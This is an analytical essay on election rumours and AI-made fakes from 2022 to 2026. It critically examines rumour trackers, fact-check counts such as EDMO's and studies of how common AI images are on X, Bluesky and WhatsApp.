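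A rumour about overseas voters went through the whole process. In early September the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit began publishing articles alleging that Democrats would cheat through the law that lets citizens abroad vote. Trump repeated the claim on Truth Social on 23 September, and a student found a screenshot of his post on X. The articles used pictures of a web form that helps voters apply for a ballot, as though filling it in were enough to register a foreigner. Experts told the team that it was not enough, and the team published its analysis on 1 October. The rumour continued. Elon Musk posted about it, the Republican National Committee sued over overseas ballots in two states, and a debunked 2020 video about Iranian hackers circulated again. All of this material was either genuine or several years old.

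According to the project's memos, rumours often mislead in one of five familiar ways. In Scientific American's *These Are the Rumors and Misinformation to Watch for on Election Day* (2024), Starbird described three ways rumours mislead: they assign bad intent to officials, overlook the remedy and exaggerate the impact. A mistake in Palm Beach County, Florida, can illustrate all three. About 250 ballots emailed to overseas voters named the Democratic vice-presidential candidate as "Tom" Walz instead of Tim. The county soon corrected them, but some Democratic-leaning users presented the error as a Republican scheme. Speaking to Public News Service (2024) about Pennsylvania, Starbird described the same progression, from a true report that a machine isn't working to a story about something much larger.

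The team's examples include at least two other methods. Some people treated ordinary procedure as suspicious, as in 2020, when they mistook rented vans carrying ballots for a smuggling operation. Others cut genuine street interviews or gave them false subtitles, so that non-citizens seemed to admit to voting. Generative AI could have replaced these edited interviews, since a forger can now invent one, but it is little use to someone exaggerating a misprint.

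Events after the vote fit the idea that rumours depend on stakes and doubt. According to the Center for Informed Public's *Rapid Research Memo November 8* (2024), talk of fraud had mostly died down by the end of election day, except in Arizona, where the Senate race was still undecided. On Truth Social, Telegram, Gettr and Gab, influencers concluded that Trump's win had been "too big to rig". This supports the idea less than it seems to, because the side that had posted most of the fraud rumours in earlier elections had just won. In September, *An Election Rumoring Timeline* (Starbird, McClure Haughey and colleagues, 2024) had predicted that the losing side would be more likely to spread them. Some Democrats speculated on Bluesky about bomb threats and missing votes, but no candidate or prominent influencer took up the stories, and they did not spread widely.

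The largest new rumour of that week was about the previous election. Harris seemed to have received some 20 million fewer votes than Biden had in 2020, and people argued that Biden's votes must therefore have been fake. An account with 61,000 followers raised the question at about 1.30 on Wednesday morning. The rumour began to spread widely six hours later, when the financial site ZeroHedge, with about two million followers, posted a chart of the two totals that anyone could have made in a spreadsheet. About seven minutes after that, Dinesh D'Souza, who had directed a film alleging fraud in 2020, called the gap proof of fraud. The chart was misleading because millions of ballots were still uncounted.

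### Truth Social, and whether repetition works

Truth Social is a good place to study rumours on their own, because nearly all its users support Trump, its founder. For *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) downloaded 14.9 million posts by about 190,000 users, most of them from September to December 2024. They counted a post as a rumour only if it contradicted the facts on one of five subjects on which the US cybersecurity agency had published corrections: inaccurate voter rolls, fraud with mail ballots, tampering with drop boxes, insecure voting software and votes cast for the dead. A small language model and a list of keywords picked out about 7% of posts as possible rumours, and GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, then checked each of those twice.

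The detector flagged 98,715 posts as rumours, or 0.66% of the total, and more than 85% of them concerned mail ballots or voter rolls. About 27% of the users who posted anything had posted or reposted at least one. The 0.66% may be too low. A human checker read 250 flagged posts and agreed with 223, then found no missed rumours among 250 unflagged ones. Casanova and Alvarez call this perfect recall, but with a sample that small, up to about 1.2% of unflagged posts could still be rumours, which would be nearly twice as many as the detector flagged.

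The rumour posts comprised 9,578 originals and 89,137 reposts, so the average rumour was reposted 9.3 times, compared with 0.23 times for the average post of any kind. In the formula for cascades, these averages correspond to reproduction numbers (R) of about 0.90 and 0.19. The conversion is rough, because the sample covers perhaps a fifth of the platform's active users and the number of reposts varied enormously between posts. Five accounts, led by Trump's, drew about 35% of all the rumour reposts. A rumour that started with Trump also spread through more than one cascade. After he posted a claim about 100,000 Arizona voters on 17 September, The Gateway Pundit, Kari Lake and others posted their own versions within the hour, and together these spread the rumour well beyond the reach of his own post.

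Posts on the same theme rose by 60% in the week after that claim, and by 35% after an earlier one about Pennsylvania. Casanova and Alvarez attribute the increases to Trump. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, since rumours were becoming more common as the election approached.

Their main psychological claim is that repetition makes people share. They report that users were nearly 10% more likely to reshare a rumour after ten or more exposures, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. They link this to the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more credible. Unfortunately, their measure can't separate that effect from simple accumulation. For each number of exposures *k*, they took the users who had met a rumour at least *k* times and calculated what fraction had shared it by then. Suppose that every exposure carries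 the same 1% chance of a share. The chance of having shared after ten exposures is then:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

So the curve would climb to nearly 10% even if the tenth exposure were no more persuasive than the first. A proper test would check whether users who had not yet shared the rumour were more likely to do so at the tenth exposure than at the first. Users who see a rumour ten times also tend to follow more people who spread rumours, so they probably already differ from other users. The study also measured sharing rather than belief. It is much better evidence that a few accounts dominate than that repetition persuades, which matters for AI because a text generator can easily repeat a rumour.

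### What people sent to the tiplines

In autumn 2024 Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, ran an exchange of more than 30 news, fact-checking and civic organisations covering the US election. Several of them ran tiplines on WhatsApp and Messenger, where people could send in a rumour and ask about it. These tips show what puzzles readers, which social media feeds don't. The overwhelming majority of tips about election integrity contained photos taken out of context, misleading captions or wrong explanations of official documents.

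The examples resemble those on X. The Texas secretary of state advised that naturalised citizens could use a certain kind of temporary driving licence as identification at the polls, and people passed this off as proof that non-citizens could vote. A page of Pennsylvania's public data listed voters who had asked for a mail ballot twice. Viral posts called this fraud, though the page also showed that officials had refused the duplicates. Some posts were fabricated, including an invented headline from *The Atlantic* and false vote counts in CNN's style, but their makers had usually used photo-editing software or crude cutting and pasting. In the most elaborate case, a man claimed on video to be a Haitian immigrant who had voted for Harris in two Georgia counties. The FBI traced the video to Russian operatives, who had staged it with a real person.

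Meedan found that the popular AI pictures were mostly fantasies that nobody was meant to take literally, such as Trump cuddling a kitten and a duck in a lake, or wading through floodwater after Hurricane Helene. After the vote, partners in India received a picture of Trump and Elon Musk wearing silk in saffron, the colour of the country's governing party.

Meedan published no totals, so "overwhelming majority" can't be turned into a percentage. People also send tiplines only what they doubt, so nobody would submit a fake that convinced everyone. Meedan and the University of Washington agree, but their findings aren't entirely independent, because both were partners in the Brennan Center's *Election Rumors*, a project that tracked rumours month by month. Still, a tipline and a search of X have different weaknesses, and both found misread documents and real photos far more often than convincing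 fakes.

### The 2026 midterms and the Houston ballots

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, kept a tracker of false claims about the midterms. By 26 October it had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims on 12 platforms. That is an average of 13.5 appearances per claim, so NewsGuard must have counted some claims more than once on the same platform. The tracker covers false claims however people made them, so the total doesn't show how many involved AI. The count also stops eight days before the vote, and in 2022 rumours peaked on election day. The 32 claims can't be compared with the 135 rumours of 2022, because NewsGuard selected its claims, while the Washington team searched for every rumour within its scope.

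Posts during the 2026 campaign falsely claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 ballots in Houston, and passed off pictures of something else as the seizure. This makes the rumour a cheap fake, and a useful example for working through the ten factors with the questions in the Election Integrity Partnership's *Election Rumor Threat Framework* (2022).

The rumour scores highly on uncertainty because the public can't see into a ballot store, and federal agents often say nothing about an investigation, so their silence doesn't count as a denial. The framework's test of trust is whether local officials have made errors that drew public criticism. Officials in Houston's county had done so in November 2022, when some polling places ran short of ballot paper and losing candidates went to court. The rumour's significance depends on the race. Twenty thousand votes could easily decide a local contest,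 but about 8 million Texans voted in the 2022 midterms, so a statewide result would have to be extremely close for them to change it.

The story was also familiar. Starbird and her colleagues had logged dozens of rumours in 2020 about lost, found, stolen or dumped ballots, and in January 2026 FBI agents had taken ballots from the 2020 election out of a county building near Atlanta. The rumour added a raid in Houston before the votes were counted, and an exact figure. It could appeal emotionally to people on either side. Someone who believes that Democrats cheat could read the seizure as proof that agents had caught them, and someone who distrusts Trump's FBI could read it as the government stealing votes.

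The pictures supplied the compelling evidence, and AI could have made a real difference there, though perhaps more to fact-checkers than to readers. A reverse image search can find the original of a misattributed photo, but a generated picture of agents loading boxes has no original to find. The person who posts it gives up the credibility of a real photograph but removes the easiest way to disprove it, which may be worthwhile for a rumour that lasts two days.

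Participatory potential looks low. Few Houston voters could have had photos to post, since the raid never took place, although they could still post that their own ballot seemed to be missing. To judge the remaining factors, which are the rumour's position in the social network and whether fake accounts pushed it, an analyst needs to know who posted it, who passed it on and in what order. In 2022 Twitter gave that information to any university team that asked.

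### What changed, and what monitors can no longer see

Between 2022 and 2024 the themes changed more than the kinds of evidence did. Non-citizen voting was tenth on the list in 2022, in the form of Colorado's postcards. In 2024 Starbird called it a major theme of the election, and it was among the falsehoods that most often reached Meedan's tiplines. She cited a study of 42 jurisdictions in 2016 that estimated non-citizens had cast about 30 of 23.5 million votes. The theme grew because Trump and his allies talked constantly about immigrants voting, and their audience took small errors as evidence of it. New software didn't cause the change. The Truth Social study can't measure this shift, because none of its five categories is specific to non-citizens.

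The leading spreaders overlapped, and the main newcomer to the rankings, Trump, had spread election rumours before. He was absent from Twitter for most of the 2022 campaign, when Lake and the activist Charlie Kirk were among the most-shared voices. By 2024 Trump was the biggest source of rumours on Truth Social. The Gateway Pundit was the second most-linked site in the 2022 data, and in 2024 it helped to start the overseas voting rumour. All of them were established and had large audiences, and none owed their position to AI. A tally of claims and appearances can't show whether the same people led in 2026.

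Tracking rumours has become much harder. After Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, the company raised the price of its data beyond what universities could afford. The Washington team switched to Brandwatch, which could chart the volume of posts on X but gave them smaller datasets than before. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to search Facebook and Instagram. The team had access to its replacement, but restrictions on publishing and using the data made it useless for quick work. Tomson and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-built database, which contains the posts that a few students noticed, is not representative of what people were saying online.

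There are also fewer monitors now. Four organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020, and two of them continued in 2022. Lawsuits and political attacks followed. Stanford's half of the partnership wound down by June 2024, and the University of Washington carried on without it, while a university helped pay for its legal defence. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which had helped fund the 2024 project, cancelled many grants for misinformation research.

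These losses affect some questions about AI much more than others. Researchers don't need privileged data to tell whether a viral picture is an old photo with a new caption, so they can still check the finding that most election rumours start from real material. But monitors can no longer follow a rumour from share to share across a whole platform, as they could in 2022, so they can't test whether posts with an AI picture spread further than similar posts without one. They would also probably miss a large number of unremarkable accounts posting machine-written versions of the same story, because no single post would stand out enough for anyone to log it.

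## Counts of AI fakes among known falsehoods

Rumour monitors start with a story and look at what it is based on, while other researchers start with fakes or falsehoods that have already been identified. Some list the AI fakes found during a campaign and examine their purpose. Others count how many of the falsehoods debunked by fact-checkers involved AI. The counts for 2024 seemed reassuring, but AI's share of debunked falsehoods in Europe has risen a great deal since then.

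### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had thought that generative AI only reduced propagandists' costs. At the end of 2024 they checked that view against a list from WIRED magazine's AI Elections Project, which tracked known uses of AI to make political content in that year's elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they judged whether each case on the list was meant to deceive and estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. The title uses "deepfake" loosely, since the cases include openly translated campaign speeches.

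Kapoor and Narayanan counted a case as deceptive if its maker wanted people to believe something false, for example with a clip of a candidate saying words they never said. They did not count parody, chatbot errors, or AI that a campaign used openly. Of the 78 cases, 39 were deceptive. Four of those were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among 74 of political communication, or 47%. Campaigns or their supporters accounted for 22 of the non-deceptive cases, and 19 of those seem to have been meant to improve campaign material. In another, an Arizona news outlet made deepfakes to show readers how easy they are to make.

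Intent is hard to judge, and it can change when someone else shares a picture. In August 2024 Donald Trump shared images that implied Taylor Swift and her fans were backing him. Some were AI-made pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, taken from a post labelled "satire". Two others were real photos of a Trump supporter. Whoever made the AI pictures may have been joking, but in Trump's post the pictures helped suggest an endorsement that Swift had not given.

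Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff of Purdue University keep a similar list, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. By December 2024 most of its entries were satire, according to Tuquero. Attempts to damage someone's reputation came next, followed by entertainment. Daniel Schiff described the hostile ones as extensions of old political themes, such as Harris as a communist or Trump as a fascist. Neither list covers falsehoods made without AI. Their totals are also a poor guide to trends, because a list grows when its compilers search harder.

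For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor would have charged, and none of the estimates came to more than a few hundred dollars. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it. The magician who made it with AI told reporters that it took 20 minutes and cost $1. AI therefore cut the cost by a factor of perhaps several hundred, but any organised campaign could already afford the higher price.

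This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that AI removes a real obstacle for people who want to invent a politician's words. Anyone hiring an impersonator has to find one who is willing and will keep quiet, and a few hundred dollars is a lot for somebody posting from home for fun. The estimates also cover only fakes that people made and others noticed, all before the video generators of 2025. One entry in WIRED's list turned out to be a video with a hired actor. That supports the claim that people can make fakes without AI, but it also means that the list's compilers could confuse acted videos with AI ones.

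Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised that the list was so short, and they accept that it may be missing many cases. For comparison, they cite the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, whose list for the 2024 elections has 133 entries and goes back to September 2023. But two short lists may have the same gaps, especially if both draw on the news. Kapoor and Narayanan compare only the totals, and it would be more useful to know how far the lists overlap. If two lists are independent, the fewer entries they share, the more cases both have probably missed.

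### The AI share in 2024

The News Literacy Project, a US media literacy non-profit, catalogued false claims about the 2024 election, whether or not they involved AI. It found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. AI therefore accounted for about one in eight of the two types combined, and probably a smaller share of all the claims, since some were likely plain text. Cheap fakes also far outnumbered deepfakes in two poorer democracies. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an Indian fact-checker who reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and a ratio of more than 20 to 1 in Bangladesh.

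Meta's figure is the lowest. Tuquero quotes Nick Clegg, then the company's president for global affairs, who wrote in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics came to "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". As Clegg worded it, the figure compares AI content on those topics with misinformation on any subject, so it is not the AI share of election falsehoods. If a quarter of all fact-checked misinformation was political, AI could have accounted for as much as 4% of the political falsehoods. If only a tenth was, AI could have accounted for as much as 10%, which is close to the News Literacy Project's result.

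The Abundance Institute, a US non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, searched the news instead of social media. Over about 42 weeks from 21 January 2024, it collected some 46,000 articles from American sites, each containing a term for deception, a term for AI and a term for the election. Its staff then looked for headlines that recurred across several sites and read those articles. Its *Part V*, published after the vote, lists the 19 incidents they found. Eight of them (42%) did not involve generative AI, although the coverage mentioned it. In one, Trump accused Harris, without evidence, of using AI to fake the crowd at a Detroit rally.

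The 42% measures how often claims of AI use were mistaken. It does not measure how common cheap fakes were, because a cheap fake that nobody connected with AI could not be listed. The institute also reports that every incident involving generative AI was met with fact-checking, and takes this as a sign of public resilience. But a fake that no journalist recognised as AI would not have been counted as an incident.

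The institute's counts of press coverage are less reliable than its list of incidents. It counted 17,161 articles about an altered campaign advertisement by Senator Mike Braun of Indiana, but only 2,243 about the fake Biden call. The four incidents with the highest totals are the four whose keywords included "AI" as a separate term. Those totals add up to more than 70,000, well over the size of the whole collection. Any headline containing those two letters probably counted towards all four. The error doesn't affect the list, but it makes the ranking of incidents by coverage unreliable. Neither the list nor the ranking is evidence for or against the institute's conclusion that AI did no harm to the election, because the institute never measured what voters saw or believed.

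### European fact-checks from 2023 to 2026

The longest-running series comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body. Each month it asks fact-checking organisations in the EU and Norway how many articles they published and how many of those dealt with material made or manipulated with AI. In March 2023, the first month counted, 47 of 1,006 articles did. *EDMO Starts Monitoring Disinformation Generated by AI*, a notice from EDMO's central European branch, CEDMO, called the share quite low but added that the few AI fakes had circulated widely.

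The share began to climb fast in the autumn of 2025. EDMO (2025) announced a record of 12% for October and expected further rises because new generators had come out through the year. It announced another record a month later (EDMO, 2025), and *EDMO's AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise (2026)* extended the series to the end of the year. In January 2026, one article in five involved AI.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | Involving AI | Share | Reported by |
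|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1,006 | 47 | 5% | CEDMO |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | EDMO |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% | EDMO |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | EDMO |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | EDMO |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | EDMO |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% | Jornal Económico |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | EDMO |

The 12% share in October 2025 was a record, so no month of 2024 can have been higher. The low shares of 2024 no longer hold for European fact-checks, but the steady rise that EDMO expected has not continued. The share was 20% in both January and March 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026). It then fell in April and May, according to *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), from the Portuguese broadcaster RTP. It rose four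 points to 15% in June, which puts May at about 11%. The July figure comes from Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). The share dropped again in August and returned to 15% in September.

These movements follow the news more closely than new software releases. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran Fuel Disinformation in Europe* (2026) linked January's record to the US capture of Venezuela's president, protests in Iran, farmers' protests in Europe and the killing of two people by immigration agents in Minneapolis. The Spanish fact-checkers Maldita traced some of the protest videos to a network of TikTok accounts that made them for money. In March, 39% of all the articles concerned the war on Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026). The probable cause in June was a craze for AI clips of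 football supporters in the stands, many of them sexualised, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

The series covers all kinds of falsehood, and elections are a small part of it. The September examples in EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) include floods in Nepal and Tibet, a volcano in Indonesia and Ukrainians dragged off to the front. Two of the AI fakes showed politicians, but neither was about a vote. One put a Palestinian flag on the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, at the United Nations, and the other sat the late French president François Mitterrand at dinner with a Nazi official. One of January's most significant national stories was the false claim that Spain's plan to regularise migrants would let about 500,000 of them vote in the 2027 general election. It did not rely on an image, and it closely resembles the American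 stories about non-citizens voting.

AI footage should spread most easily after a distant war or disaster, when many people want to see what happened and there may be little genuine film. Genuine film is usually much easier to find on election day in a country full of smartphones. An AI share of 15% or 20% among known falsehoods on all subjects may therefore overstate AI's part in rumours about ballots, though it might understate its part in rumours about candidates.

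Counts of fact-check articles cannot show whether AI fakes are replacing other falsehoods, because the total depends on how many articles fact-checkers have time to write. Articles about AI fakes rose from 210 in October 2025 to 325 in January 2026, while articles about other falsehoods fell from 1,512 to 1,308. But output per organisation has changed little: 23 organisations averaged 44 articles each in March 2023, and 34 averaged 48 in January 2026. Their output might have looked much the same if the number of falsehoods in circulation had doubled.

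### What fact-checkers pick and what they miss

Fact-checkers choose what to check. They may favour AI fakes, which make a good story, or avoid pictures that they take for obvious jokes. If they pick AI-made falsehoods at a different rate from the rest, the relation between their articles and the falsehoods in circulation is:

(AI articles ÷ other articles) = (rate for AI items ÷ rate for other items) × (AI falsehoods ÷ other falsehoods)

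In EDMO's data, the ratio on the left-hand side rose about fivefold, from 47 ÷ 959, or 0.049, in March 2023 to 325 ÷ 1,308, or 0.248, in January 2026. Either AI falsehoods became about five times as common relative to others, or fact-checkers became about five times as inclined to pick them, or some of each. Fact-checkers' habits could have changed a lot over nearly three years, and the network's membership changed too. But the ratio rose by a factor of 1.8 between October 2025 and January 2026 alone, and dozens of newsrooms are unlikely to have changed how they choose stories that much in three months. Most of that rise probably reflects more AI material among the falsehoods they came across.

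Fact-checkers also have to recognise a fake as AI-made. A very good one may pass for a real recording, so nobody debunks it, or fact-checkers may debunk the story without realising that software made the picture. They can seldom tell whether a language model wrote a false post, so counts like EDMO's must miss most AI-written text. Fact-checkers should miss more as generators improve, which may partly explain the lack of a clear rise since January 2026. They can also mistake filmed video for AI. In October 2024 a man on X pretended to be a former pupil of Tim Walz and accused him of misconduct. The video's poor quality and visual distortions could have suggested AI, but experts consulted by the Washington Post thought the man was probably an actor, as the Abundance Institute recounts.

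Even counts of fact-checks from the same month differ. ImageWhisperer, a website for checking suspicious images, uses an AI model to sort claims from Google's worldwide index of fact-checks. Its *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) for March found that 313 of 943 claims (33%) involved AI, while EDMO's share was 20%. ImageWhisperer's share was 34% in April, when EDMO's was falling, and 25% in May, but the May figure is based on only 379 claims, fewer than half as many as in April. ImageWhisperer's method is cruder than a questionnaire sent to fact-checkers, and I would not rely on its monthly changes. The most common type of claim in its March sample was still old material in a new context.

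EDMO counts articles rather than distinct falsehoods, so one picture that spreads through ten countries may produce ten articles. This gives extra weight to fakes that spread across countries, though only roughly.

### One set of posts, eight percentages

The share of AI fakes depends heavily on the total they are measured against. In an invented example, 10,000 posts about a county election appear in one week. AI pictures or clips accompany 100 of them, of which 60 are jokes or open campaign art. The other 40 are among 400 posts that push false claims. Of the remaining false posts, 160 use cheap fakes and 200 use only words.

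The 400 false posts repeat 40 distinct claims. Six of these claims have AI pictures, but only two began with one. Fact-checkers have time to write 20 articles about the election, and they cover all six claims with AI pictures because those are striking and easy to disprove. They also publish 80 articles on health, scams and other subjects. The false posts get 500,000 views in total, including 10,000 for the 40 posts with AI.

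| What someone might report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of all posts about the election | 100 ÷ 10,000 | 1% |
| AI share of false posts | 40 ÷ 400 | 10% |
| AI share of false posts with a picture or clip | 40 ÷ 200 | 20% |
| Share of false claims that began with an AI fake | 2 ÷ 40 | 5% |
| AI share of election fact-checks | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| AI election items as a share of all fact-checks | 6 ÷ 100 | 6% |
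| Share of AI posts that push a false claim | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| AI share of views of false posts | 10,000 ÷ 500,000 | 2% |

All eight are correct. Meta's statement resembles the 6%, the News Literacy Project's ratio is closest to the 20%, and Kapoor and Narayanan's result resembles the 40%. EDMO's share would resemble the 30% if it covered only elections. That 30% is twice the 15% that fact-checkers would have found by picking claims at random, since six of the 40 claims have AI pictures.

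If one of the 40 deceptive AI pictures went viral and collected another 500,000 views, the first seven percentages would stay the same, but the last would rise from 2% to 51%.

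## How much of the feed was AI-made, and who saw it

Fact-checkers and rumour monitors look at posts that somebody has already found suspicious. To find out how common AI material is in ordinary political talk, researchers have to collect posts before anyone has judged them, identify those with AI-made material and, if the platform allows it, count the views. Few teams have done this around an election. Their results suggest that roughly a tenth of political images on X were AI-made in 2024 and 2025. The one study that also compared views found that those images got very few.

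### One week in Canada

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the vote. The team searched X for words such as "carney", "poilievre" and "#cdnpoli", and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. An image classifier scored each picture for how likely it was to be AI-made. The team calls every picture above the cut-off a deepfake, including cartoons and jokes, so "AI-made image" is a safer term.

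The classifier flagged 5.9% of the images. A second model sorted these by apparent purpose and put 49.4% of them in two harmless groups, political satire or symbolism and pictures with no political content. The team describes this as most of the flagged images, though it is just under half. The rest attacked somebody, hinted at a conspiracy, promoted a party or leader, targeted an identity group or imitated a real news photo. The team reports no check of the second model's sorting.

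Right-leaning users' images were flagged as AI-made more often than left-leaning users' (9.2% against 3.9%), but much of that gap comes from where people post. Over half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare, while 94% of the right-leaning posts were on X. Within X, the rates were 9.7% for right-leaning users and 6.4% for left-leaning users. On Bluesky, the rate was very slightly higher for left-leaning users.

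### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To test the classifier, the team ran it on 1,220 images from their own collection that they had verified by hand. It caught 77.9% of the 163 AI-made images and passed 99.2% of the 1,057 real ones. Missed AI images make the measured share too low, and false alarms on real images make it too high. If *p* is the true share, *s* the hit rate (0.779) and *f* the false-alarm rate (0.008), the measured share *m* is:

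m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the three platforms together, the corrected AI-made share is (0.0586 − 0.008) ÷ 0.771, or about 6.6%. At that rate, 656 of every 10,000 images are AI-made, and the classifier catches 511 of them. It also flags 75 of the 9,344 real images, for a total of 586 flags, or the 5.9% that the team measured.

The table applies the same correction to each platform, using the team's counts.

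| Platform | Posts | Flagged | Measured share | Corrected share | Flags that are probably false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 9,516 | 7.9% | 9.1% | 9% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 1,441 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 36% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 48 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 23% |
| All three | 187,778 | 11,005 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13% |

Livernoche and colleagues say their figures are underestimates, which is true of X and the total, but the Bluesky figure is probably an overestimate. Almost all the images on Bluesky were real, so even with a tiny false-alarm rate, the number of real images the classifier wrongly flagged was higher than the number of AI images it missed. With this classifier, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 3.5% of images are AI-made. Below that, the measured share is too high.

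False alarms become a much bigger problem when AI images are very rare. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) searched 14,989,385 Twitter profile pictures and found AI-made faces on 7,723 accounts, or 0.052%. The Canadian classifier would have raised about 120,000 false alarms on that many pictures, about fifteen for every account the study found. The researchers could do the search only because they had adapted a detector to this one kind of picture and first removed images without a clear face.

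A correction also depends on how precisely the two error rates are known. The classifier passed 99.2% of 1,057 real images, so it wrongly flagged about eight. A count that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.5%, and that range alone puts the true share between 0.9% and 2.4% on Bluesky and between 8.3% and 9.7% on X. The real false-alarm rate may be near 1.5% or above it. The team mentions that many of the flagged non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays, which suggests that the classifier flagged ordinary graphics more often than it did in the test.

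### Who saw the Canadian images

X shows how many views each post has had, and the team recorded these counts six months after the election. Posts with flagged images made up 7.9% of the posts from X but got only 0.5% of the views, so the average flagged post got roughly a seventeenth as many views as the average other post. Politically harmful AI images got 0.1% of the views.

Account size probably explains much of the difference in views. The people who posted the most AI images generally had small followings, and accounts with large followings seldom posted any. The team found that flagged posts got fewer views within every political leaning, but did not compare accounts of similar size. So the results show that few people saw these images, but not whether an AI image gets fewer views than a photograph posted by the same account.

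Images that imitated news photographs or other realistic scenes were less common than most kinds of AI image, but they got more views than the attacks, conspiracy pictures and hateful images, and fewer than only the two harmless groups. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that a few credible fabrications are much more dangerous than a flood of AI images. This fits the idea that AI helps most when somebody wants to show a candidate doing something that never happened. But views don't show whether people believed the images, and the study used a model to identify which ones looked realistic.

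Six months later, 13.8% of the posts with flagged images had disappeared from X, compared with 13.0% of the others. X did not remove all of these posts, since authors also delete their own, but the similar rates suggest that it was not singling out AI images. The deletions also affect the view counts, because a deleted post presumably no longer shows one. If X had removed a very popular fake within a few days, its views would be missing from the 0.5%.

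The study covers one week and excludes video. It also leaves out reposts, so the 7.9% applies to what people on X posted, which may differ a lot from what appeared in their feeds.

### X in the summer of 2024

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure for the United States in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*. They studied 24.7 million posts about the presidential election from July to September 2024, which included about 2.5 million images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they used to detect AI-generated images, flagged 12.33% of those it could classify. They trained a separate classifier for text, which flagged 1.37% of posts.

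It is harder to correct these figures, because the test images did not come from the posts under study. The team tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI images, mostly from a Reddit forum and the website of the image generator Midjourney, and on 1,200 other pictures from a general web collection. Election feeds are full of captioned memes and screenshots, on which the model may do worse. The team also reports only one score, an F1 of 0.96, which combines the two kinds of mistake. When a test has equal numbers of AI and other images, the score is:

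F1 = 2s ÷ (1 + s + f)

Many combinations of detection and false-alarm rates give 0.96. The model might detect 92% of AI images and wrongly flag no real ones, in which case the true share on X was about 13%. Or it might detect every AI image and wrongly flag 8% of real ones, in which case the true share was about 4%. The difference between the 12.33% from 2024 and the 7.9% from Canada could therefore come entirely from the detectors, so it doesn't show that AI images became less common.

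The text figure is even less certain. The classifier flagged 1.37% of all posts, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been much higher than that, but every flag could be a false alarm. If the classifier works as well on real posts as it did in its test, the true share of AI-written text was between zero and 1.5%. It may work less well, because the AI posts in the test were rewrites of real tweets about the 2020 election, and a campaign that gave its software other instructions might produce text that the classifier misses.

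According to Chen and colleagues, 23% of the users who posted images shared at least one made with AI. Errors add up when researchers count people instead of images. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, someone who posts six real images has a 22% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged as AI-made.

The team also stresses that 10% of the users who posted images shared 80% of the AI ones. But only 23% of these users shared any AI images, so that 10% is more than two fifths of those who did. The team compares this with research on the 2016 election, which found that 0.1% of Twitter users shared nearly 80% of the fake news. The sharing of AI images was spread far more evenly across users, either because ordinary users enjoyed making and sharing them or because scattered images wrongly flagged as AI-made made it look as if many users shared them occasionally.

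### Viral messages on WhatsApp in India

Outsiders can't sample WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted, so Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* uses data from volunteers. About 400 people in rural northern India donated over a million items from more than 1,000 groups. Researchers manually checked about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were AI-made.

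Several of these were misleading, but none of the examples is about voting. Some were futuristic pictures that people passed off as the real new railway station in Ayodhya. Another was a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. The researchers found no AI-written text. Garimella suggests this may be because tools for Hindi were still new, or because such text is hard to recognise.

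This count includes only messages that had already spread widely, so it is closer to a measure of reach than a share of all posts would be. It also avoids the detector errors that affect the X studies, though human coders can miss a good fake. Its main weakness is that the sample ends half a year before India began voting. The volunteers also don't represent the country, or even their own state.

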